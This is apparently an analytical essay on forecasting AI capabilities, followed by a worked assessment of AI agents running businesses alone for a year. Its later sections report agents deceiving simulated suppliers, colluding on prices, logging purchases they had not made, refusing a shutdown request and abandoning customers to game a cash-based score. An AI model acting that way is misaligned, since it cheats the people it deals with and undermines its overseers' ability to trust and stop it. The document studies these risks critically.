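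He answers yes to both. He thinks there is a real chance of transformative AI within about ten years. If so, its architecture would probably resemble that of present systems, as DeepSeek's R1 resembles GPT-2, and today's leading AI companies would probably build it. He also expects large institutions to change little before then.

The comparison with GPT-2 can also count against his argument. R1 appeared six years after GPT-2 and shares much of its design, but OpenAI did not mention agents that might delete a company's database in its 2019 warning about GPT-2. An assessor needs to know what a system will be able to do, and cannot work that out just from knowing that its design resembles an earlier system's.

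The test about the rest of the world has a different limitation, because it concerns the moment when transformative AI arrives, and such AI would by definition then start to change everything else. Present institutions may therefore be a fair guide to the first year after that but a poor guide by the tenth.

Lazar considers the objection that early speculation is useless because people will discard it once they have better evidence. He hopes philosophers can prepare something like an emergency procedure that others can adapt at short notice. This seems worthwhile if the preparation takes more time than people are likely to have after a warning.

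He suggests three ways of working on transformative AI. The most cautious is to examine somebody else's vision of the future. For example, if a company says it is building safe superintelligence, an ethicist can ask how voters would control it, since a system could do what its makers intended and still take important decisions away from the public. The ethicist only has to take the company's stated aim seriously, not predict that it will succeed. Nordmann recommended much the same thing under the name "vision assessment".

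A bolder approach is to forecast some capabilities and look for the assumptions they would undermine. Moral and political theories assume that people have roughly similar abilities and depend on one another. A software agent might be able to copy itself, split in two or merge with another. If such agents ever deserved moral rights, "one person, one vote" would be hard to apply to an agent that could make a thousand copies of itself before an election. This approach gives future philosophers a list of assumptions they will have to revise, but doesn't explain how to revise them.

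The most ambitious approach is to develop an ethical or political theory for the transformed society. Lazar thinks this is better justified if the author explains how today's society could turn into the imagined one, instead of only describing life ten years after the change. The explanation gives critics particular steps to dispute, though each added step is also another chance to be wrong.

### How well people have forecast AI

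Both the technological horizon and the work on transformative AI depend on people being able to project capabilities at least roughly. In October 2026, Todd, who writes about the future of AI, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32 per cent by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasters | 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026 |
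| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23 per cent by the end of 2026, well above average | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly rate of revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
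| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. But most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

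Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that when progress is exponential, a rise from 10 to 20 per cent is as big a step as a rise from 2 to 4 per cent.

The Remote Labor Index illustrates the second error. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare an agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The highest success rate of any agent rose from 2.5 per cent of the projects in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026.

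Extending those results in a straight line would have given a forecast of about 23 per cent four months later, while assuming that the score would keep multiplying at the same rate would have given about 41 per cent. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, which is about 16 times the original score, or four doublings in a little over a year. The score can't keep growing at this rate, because two more doublings would take it above 100 per cent.

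Some of the improvement also came from how the testers ran the agents. In July, a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. The leading model could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the others. An assessor who looked only at the models would have missed both changes.

Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is too broad. Epoch AI checked a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 and found that the median answers were mostly good. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7 per cent. The clearest failure was on Cybench, a test of hacking, the ability behind some of the most serious incidents of 2026. The median forecast there was 20 percentage points too low.

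People can also overcorrect a forecast. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time on software tasks about 24 hours long. A model reached about 12 hours in February, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) then called the forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours. By November, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks changed, but so far the original forecast looks more accurate than the revised one.

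### How long until AI can do a year's work

The 27-hour figure comes from METR's study *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It is a model's time horizon, meaning the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. It is unrelated to Lazar's technological horizon, despite the similar name.

To estimate a time horizon, METR first measures how long each task takes people. METR then runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The time the model itself takes does not matter. METR's earlier set had 228 tasks, mostly in software, and a program scored the answers.

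Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If this continues, the horizon in hours after *m* months will be:

27 × 2^(*m* ÷ 3.6)

At 3.33 doublings a year, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year, to roughly 270 hours. A working year of 50 weeks at 40 hours is 2,000 hours, or 74 times the present horizon. Reaching that length would take 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months, so on this calculation AI would complete year-long tasks half the time by autumn 2028.

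The calculation assumes that the trend will hold. The 3.6-month figure is recent, and METR (2026) reported in January that horizons had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR also found that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. It had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

The errors in measurement would shift the forecast by only a few months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, which would move the 2028 date by about two months. A consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months at the current pace.

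Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that nobody can assume the step from 27 to 270 hours will be as hard as the step from 2.7 to 27.

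### Tests and real work

The weakest assumption is that test tasks resemble real work. A computer can check the answers to most of METR's tasks, and developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

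*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch's own work, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) gives figures for the tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand to agents. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that between March and October the agents' success rate without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 79 per cent of checks on training runs but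 failed 75 per cent of the time on one kind of complex programming.

These figures imply a horizon of about two and a half hours for real work at OpenAI, roughly a tenth of METR's figure. But the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the horizon more than doubled in seven months. Part of this increase may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate.

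*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a larger gap if agents have to succeed 80 per cent of the time. For the same models, Naam calculates that the horizon on tests is 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI. The ratio is rough because he did not have METR measurements for these models and estimated them from another index. Bad assignments also make the 80 per cent standard harder to meet. If 15 per cent of the delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would need to complete 94 per cent of the others to reach it. Still, Naam is right that a horizon measured on tidy tasks overstates what an employer would get.

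The table shows when AI would complete 2,000-hour tasks half the time under different assumptions.

| Starting point | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours (METR's tests, November 2026) | 22 months: autumn 2028 | 43 months: mid-2030 |
| 2.5 hours (delegated work at OpenAI, October 2026) | 35 months: autumn 2029 | 68 months: mid-2032 |

Progress could also stop before then, or speed up. The calculation may also use the wrong unit, because few jobs consist of a single task that lasts a year. Cotra thinks most large software projects are closer to a collection of tasks lasting a few weeks each. If so, agents that could consistently do 80 hours of work might be able to divide a project of almost any size among themselves. At METR's rate, the horizon would reach 80 hours around May 2027.

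But completing tasks "consistently" is a much higher standard than completing them half the time. If a year's work were 50 separate one-week tasks and an agent had a 99 per cent chance of completing each, it would complete all 50 about 61 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent for each task, it would almost never finish unless someone noticed the failures and had the work redone. Cotra herself doubts that splitting up projects will fully work, since people on a project benefit from understanding all of it. Hours may also be a poor measure of difficulty, since the projects in the Remote Labor Index that took people longer were not reliably harder for AI.

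### Dates and capability levels

An assessment becomes outdated sooner than planned if AI progresses faster than the assessor expected. Suppose an assessor in November 2026 covers the problems of agents with horizons of up to 270 hours and expects horizons to double every seven months. The assessor would plan to revise the work after about 23 months. If horizons instead doubled every 3.6 months, agents would pass the 270-hour limit in 12 months.

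An assessor can avoid some of this problem by tying each warning to a capability level instead of a date. A warning about agents that complete 2,000-hour tasks half the time would apply whether those agents arrived in 2028 or 2032. But the analysis behind it would hold only as far as its assumptions about society did, and by 2032 courts and legislators may have changed the rules on who pays for an agent's mistakes.

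The level must also be measurable. Cotra warned in March that METR's old tasks had become too easy to tell the best models apart, and METR had to create harder ones. An assessor should therefore define the level without relying on any one benchmark, so that others can still test for it if that benchmark is retired.

Dates still matter to anyone who needs time to prepare. Suppose a law takes 18 months to write and pass, and legislators want it in force before agents can complete 2,000-hour tasks with a 50% success rate. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they will double five times in those 18 months. Legislators would have to start when horizons reached about 63 hours, which on METR's tests would be around April 2027. If horizons double every seven months, legislators could wait until they reached about 340 hours, in early 2029.

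A new measurement in April 2027 might not show which pace is correct. The horizon would be about 63 hours at the faster pace and 42 at the slower one, and the margin of error for a single model has been much wider than the difference between them.

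## A worked assessment of an agent that runs a business alone for a year

If the trend in METR's tests continues, by about autumn 2028 AI will complete tasks that take a person a working year. One such task is running a small company for a year without human direction, with its own budget and suppliers. Several groups are already trying to make agents do this, and failures would harm customers and suppliers who may not know they are dealing with an AI. The assessment below cites sources for its facts about existing agents. The definition of the ability, the two designs, the scores and the probabilities were made for this assessment and rest on judgement.

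### How close agents have come

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes below cost. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that the company's agents were "clearly not ready" to manage businesses alone. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened.

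Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that newer models and better tools mostly ended the loss-making weeks. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which cut discounts by about 80 per cent but tripled refunds. Requiring the shopkeeper to research prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more. People still had to rescue the business. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids, and the shopkeeper offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. The shopkeeper also could not pay suppliers itself, so a human approved every purchase.

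In June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said he doubted that humans could do much better than the AI running the vending machine in Anthropic's office. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the aim as running a business with no human input. The machine had been there for roughly a year, so this is the closest anyone is known to have come to having an agent run a business alone for a year. But Anthropic's account shows that humans made or approved many decisions during that time, and most of the customers worked for the company that built the model.

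Andon Labs has since tested agents in real shops. In April 2026 it gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Five months later $60,000 was left, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A clerk told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store", and the SFGate reporter wrote that people still had to approve Luna's decisions.

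In August Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that someone first had to remind Luna of the policy it had written. Humans reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, passed a Swedish labour inspection but has not done well as a business. In its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that the cost of running the model was often at least as much as the day's revenue.

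Agents do better in simulations, which leave out practical tasks such as finding a stove. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) introduced the original test, in which models ran a simulated vending machine with widely varying results. The current version starts each model with $500 and lasts a simulated year, with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average final balance, $15,515, on the September 2026 leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times as much.

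*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is a harder test in which an agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and negotiates with large clients, but has to use sales records and complaints to infer what customers want. Sixteen models had three attempts each, and 25 of the 48 attempts ended in bankruptcy. Claude Fable 5 had the best result, $12.6 million. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million once and went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two attempts.

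A fixed set of rules, with no language model, made $15.8 million. The comparison somewhat favors the rules, because Chen and colleagues tried many settings and reported the best. But the spread between attempts matters more to a real owner, who has only one company and can't run the year three times and keep the best result.

No well-documented attempt has shown that an agent can run a business alone for a year. Somebody may be running a profitable company this way in private, but nobody could check that claim without seeing the accounts and a record of the decisions people made.

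### A definition that outsiders could check

The San Francisco shop shows why the definition must require more than survival. It lost about $8,000 a month. At that rate its money would last twelve and a half months, so it would survive its first year without ever having been a working business.

For this assessment, someone has shown the ability if all of these conditions hold:

- They publicly register at least 20 new companies before trading begins, all run by the same kind of agent.
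- Each company has at least $50,000, buys from at least five outside suppliers and sells to the public.
- For 12 months no human makes, approves or corrects a business decision. People may do physical work on the agent's instructions, and an owner may keep the power to stop the agent but must not use it.
- At least ten of the companies make a profit after paying wages, rent, tax and the cost of the agent's own computing, and an independent auditor finds no serious breach of the law.

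Registration stops a promoter from starting hundreds of companies and publicising only the one that was lucky. The success rate of one half matches METR's usual standard. A full test under this definition takes a year and at least $1 million, so agents could have the ability for some time before anyone shows it.

The assessment covers December 2026 to December 2030. It estimates a 20 per cent chance that someone will have shown the ability by the end of 2028, and a 60 per cent chance by the end of 2030. These estimates are lower than METR's tests alone would suggest, because agents do much worse on delegated work than on tests and have done worse running the real shops than the simulated ones.

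People can hand a company over to an agent before agents are able to run one. In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent meant to run "any company fully autonomously", with access to email, telephone and banking. In 2024 Lazar wrongly assumed that a known flaw would delay a product. The assessment therefore includes harm from agents that try to run a company and fail.

### Technology level: a year of pursuing one goal

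Some issues would arise whatever the company sold. One is that rare errors become likely over a long enough period. Suppose an agent makes 40 decisions a day, and one decision in 10,000 does serious damage. In a year it makes 14,600 decisions, so the chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − 0.9999^14,600 ≈ 77 per cent

If someone caught four out of five damaging decisions in time, the chance would fall to about 25 per cent. The agent's own notes may not help that person. When about 25 Fortune journalists gave an Andon Labs agent dozens of requests at once, it recorded some purchases it had not made, then ordered everything the night before the deadline.

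An owner's stated goal can also differ from what the owner wants, a problem Amodei and colleagues described in 2016. In 2025 the shopkeeper gave away too much, and Anthropic thinks this was probably because its developers had trained it to be helpful. The models of 2026 have erred in the opposite direction. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived simulated suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

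Competing agents may also agree to overcharge. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an earlier test in which three models began coordinating prices by email. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. The newer models did not collude when Andon Labs tested them together in September, so this behaviour is not inevitable. The tests also don't show that an agent would cheat a real supplier. But Andon Labs had asked the models to make as much money as they could, and many owners would give the same instruction.

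A deadline creates a less obvious problem. CEO-Bench scores an agent on its cash at the end, and in their best attempts, two of the three most successful models let their customer numbers fall to zero well before then. This made sense under the test's rules, but an agent running a real company with the same goal would have no reason to keep enough money for repairs, refunds or next year's deliveries.

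An agent might also resist being switched off, since it can't make a profit after that. The evidence for this is weak. A Fortune journalist asked the Andon Labs agent to shut itself down and return control to a human, and it refused. But the journalist was a customer, and an agent that closed the shop whenever a customer asked would be useless. The same agent had rightly ignored a forged letter claiming official approval. In a better test, the request would come from someone with the authority to make it.

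### Artifact level: two products with the same model

A company could sell the same model in two products. An *owned agent* works for a named person who is legally responsible for the business. The bank refuses payments above $500 a day, outside companies keep the records, and the owner can freeze everything. An *ownerless agent* controls a company whose registered owner is a stand-in or another shell company. It has no spending limit and uses its revenue to rent its own servers.

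Someone might build an ownerless agent to collect profits while avoiding liability. An agent could also become ownerless by accident, if its owner died or lost interest and it carried on trading. British law requires a company to have at least one human director, but a director who never looks at the business satisfies that rule on paper. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that some American company laws might allow a firm with no human members, though other lawyers disagree.

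The spending limit protects the owner more than the public. It makes a sudden loss of the whole budget much less likely, but at $500 a day the agent can still spend $182,500 a year, and a $12 phone charger can burn down a house. The other parts of the design therefore have to protect customers.

One of these parts is the owner's supervision. If the owner checked all 40 decisions a day, they would be doing the agent's job, but if they only read a monthly summary, they would learn of most harm too late. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing much of the supervision before and after the agent acts. The owner first writes down rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a decision to a person. After the agent has worked for a period, the owner inspects the records and revises the instructions.

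The approach depends on foreseeing trouble, but not in every detail. Probably nobody at Anthropic would have written a rule about onions, but a rule that sent every contract for delivery more than 30 days ahead to a human would have caught the onion contract. Baum and colleagues recognise that things can still go wrong if the owner states the rules badly, the agent breaks them, or nobody inspects the result properly. They also take seriously the objection that writing instructions may give the owner an illusion of control.

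In their view, the owner must answer for what the agent does even when the owner is not at fault, because the owner had the chance to take precautions. This is a moral duty to explain what the agent did. An injured customer also needs someone who is legally required to pay.

### Who answers for an agent's contracts

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two computer programs can already form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Courts generally treat the program as a tool of whoever uses it. In 2020 Singapore's highest court upheld currency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price, after considering what the winning side's programmer had known when writing the software. That test will be harder to apply to language models, because no programmer decides what terms they will offer.

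The Air Canada decision of 2024 is of limited help. The tribunal awarded compensation because the airline had carelessly given a customer false information through its chatbot. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the airline as bound by the chatbot's promise of a cheaper fare, but the award wasn't based on a contract made by the chatbot. The decision also doesn't bind other courts, because it came from a small-claims tribunal. The practical lesson is the same on either reading, since the company that used the chatbot had to pay.

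All of these rules assume that somebody worth suing is using the agent. If an ownerless agent breaks a contract, the supplier can often claim only what is in the company's account. Suppliers to human-run companies face the same limit, but courts can ban dishonest directors from business or send them to prison. Neither punishment can deter an agent in the same way, and the stand-in director may have known nothing about the breach.

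### Turning accountability into tests

Following Brey, the assessment restates accountability as observable conditions. An injured customer must be able to find a liable person who can pay, reliable records must exist, and someone must be able to stop the agent.

| Condition | Test | Owned agent | Ownerless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer can find a liable person | A stranger with only a receipt has one week to obtain a name and address | Passes if the owner's name is on the receipt | Fails: the search ends at a stand-in or an empty company |
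| That person can pay | The company produces a valid insurance policy | Uncertain: nothing in the design requires insurance | Probably fails |
| Records exist | An auditor reconstructs 50 random decisions from bank, email and order records | Passes, because outside companies keep the records | Uncertain: the agent may be able to delete them |
| Someone can stop the agent | An unannounced drill halts all payments and messages within an hour | Passes if the owner or a deputy is always available | Fails unless a bank or server company steps in |

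The test exposes a fault in the better design, which names a person to sue but doesn't ensure that the person can pay damages. Compulsory insurance would correct this, and insurers would have their own reason to inspect the agent.

Andon Market is much closer to the owned agent. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, and its founders signed the lease, so an injured customer would know whom to sue.

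### Application level: a web shop, a lender and a care agency

A web shop will probably be the first business to meet the definition, because it needs no premises and few employees. The agent can hire a warehouse to store and post the goods. Most of its mistakes would cost customers small amounts that a bank could return, but a dangerous product could do more serious harm. One developer's agent might also run 10,000 shops, and a flaw in how it checks suppliers could then put the same faulty charger in all of them.

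A year can be too short to assess an agent that runs a lending business. Suppose the agent lends $1,000 to each of 1,000 people for three years, at 10 per cent interest a year, with the original sum due at the end. The company earns $100,000 before running costs in the first year and looks successful. If 400 borrowers pay the interest but can't repay the original sum, the company earns $300,000 in interest over three years and loses $400,000 of the money it lent. An agent judged on its first year would have no reason to refuse those 400 people, who would be left in debt.

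Lending also brings a risk of discrimination, and a rejected applicant can rarely see how the lender treated others. US law entitles applicants to the specific reasons for a refusal. To check the agent's stated reason, an inspector would have to change one detail of an application at a time and see whether the decision changed. The EU's AI Act classes systems that judge people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and its Article 14 requires human oversight of such systems, which an ownerless lender could hardly provide.

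A care agency sends workers to help elderly or disabled people at home. Suppose an AI agent runs one that arranges 60 visits a day, or 21,900 a year. If the agent gets 99.9 per cent of them right, it still misses about 22. Some missed visits would only delay a meal, but others would leave a person without insulin or lying on the floor after a fall.

The failures in Andon Labs' experiments would be far more serious here. KTVU reported problems with Luna's staff schedules. A shop can manage when a worker is late for 17 shifts, but at a care agency each late arrival could leave a client waiting for medicine. Petersson thinks agents are about two years from running a large retailer and about five from running health care businesses, mainly because of regulation and the unpredictability of the physical world.

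Stopping the agent is also dangerous at a care agency, because people would be without help the next morning, whereas stopping it at a web shop would delay some parcels. The owned agent passes the test for stopping in the table above, but it would still be unsafe at a care agency unless a human manager could take over the schedule at once. In England, care providers generally need a registered manager, who has to be a person, so an agency with no human in charge would already be illegal.

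### Ranking the issues

Brey's method has no scoring rule, so this assessment scores each issue from one to three on severity, likelihood and difficulty of reversal, then multiplies the three scores. A likelihood score of one means less than a 10 per cent chance of a documented case by the end of 2030, two means 10 to 50 per cent, and three means more than 50 per cent.

| Rank | Issue | Severity × likelihood × difficulty of reversal | Reason |
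|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A care client is seriously hurt after a scheduling error | 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 | Regulation makes such agencies rare, but nobody can undo a death |
| 2 | A harmed person can find nobody liable | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 | Anonymous web shops already exist, and agents make them cheaper to run |
| 3 | A company keeps trading after a court orders it to stop | 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 | Few people would build one, but it could move its money and software to another country |
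| 4 | A lender leaves borrowers with debts they can't repay | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | Licensing limits the number of cases, and courts can cancel some debts |
| 5 | Agents coordinate prices | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 | Each buyer loses little, but it is hard to repay them all |
| 6 | An agent deceives suppliers | 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 | Very likely, but suppliers can check invoices and refuse further orders |

The issues ranked second and third have equal scores, so the more likely one comes first. Adding the points instead of multiplying them produces more ties but never reverses the order. The scores themselves are far from certain. If a death counted for ten points instead of three, the care agency would be far ahead. Someone who expected regulators to prevent such agencies altogether would rank it lower.

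Deceiving suppliers ranks last even though the evidence for it is the best. It would rank higher if agents that lie about prices also lied about product safety, which Andon Labs or another tester could check in a simulation.

### What a checklist or a capability test would have found

An assessor using only Brey's checklist would have found several of these issues quickly, because it includes bodily harm, discrimination and, under autonomy, accountability. The assessor would also have found two issues that the three-level analysis left out. A care agency's agent would hold medical records, which raises privacy concerns, and employees might find it degrading to take orders from an AI manager. The clerk in San Francisco called Luna a "decent manager", but he works for a company whose experiment the press is watching. Brey's full method includes the checklist to cover issues that the three levels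 can miss. Both issues belong in the assessment, probably ranked about the same as unfair lending.

The checklist doesn't cover when the ability might arrive. It also wouldn't have led an assessor to notice that a one-year goal encourages bad loans, that a spending limit leaves customers unprotected, or that stopping an agent can cause harm. Those findings came from thinking about particular designs and businesses.

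A capability test gives much better evidence about what agents can do. Without Vending-Bench and CEO-Bench, the claims about deception and abandoned customers would have been guesses. But both findings came from examining what the agents did, and the scores alone would not have revealed them. GPT-6 Sol's balance of $14,428, for example, includes any money it saved by not paying for goods. Neither test could show whether a customer would find someone to hold liable, because the simulated companies have no owners to sue.

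### Recommendations and dated forecasts

The ranking supports three recommendations:

- Banks should open an account for an agent-run company only if a named person or established company accepts liability, has insurance and can freeze the account. Almost every business needs a bank, so this would catch many ownerless agents without a new agency to look for them. Agents that use only cryptocurrency would escape it.
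- Owners should judge an agent on what the company owes as well as on its cash, and should look at results beyond the first year. They should also practise stopping it.
- Regulators should require a human manager with control of the schedule at every care agency, at least until agents have met the definition in businesses where mistakes are less dangerous.

The forecasts below allow later readers to check the assessment.

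| Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone shows the ability, as defined above, by 31 December 2028 | 20 per cent |
| Someone shows it by 31 December 2030 | 60 per cent |
| If someone shows it, the companies are online businesses, not lenders or care agencies | 90 per cent |
| By 31 December 2028, a court, regulator or major newspaper describes someone who lost money to an agent-run company and could find nobody liable | 65 per cent |
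| By 31 December 2030, an official inquiry links a death or serious injury to a care schedule that an agent ran without a human manager | 15 per cent |
| By 31 December 2030, an agent-run company trades for a month after a court orders it to stop | 15 per cent |

A scorer can judge these probabilities together by averaging their scores, though a single surprise would not prove them wrong. Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 15 per cent forecast scores about 0.02 if the event doesn't happen and 0.72 if it does. An assessor who admitted ignorance by giving every event 50 per cent would average exactly 0.25, so a higher average would mean that these forecasts were worse than that.
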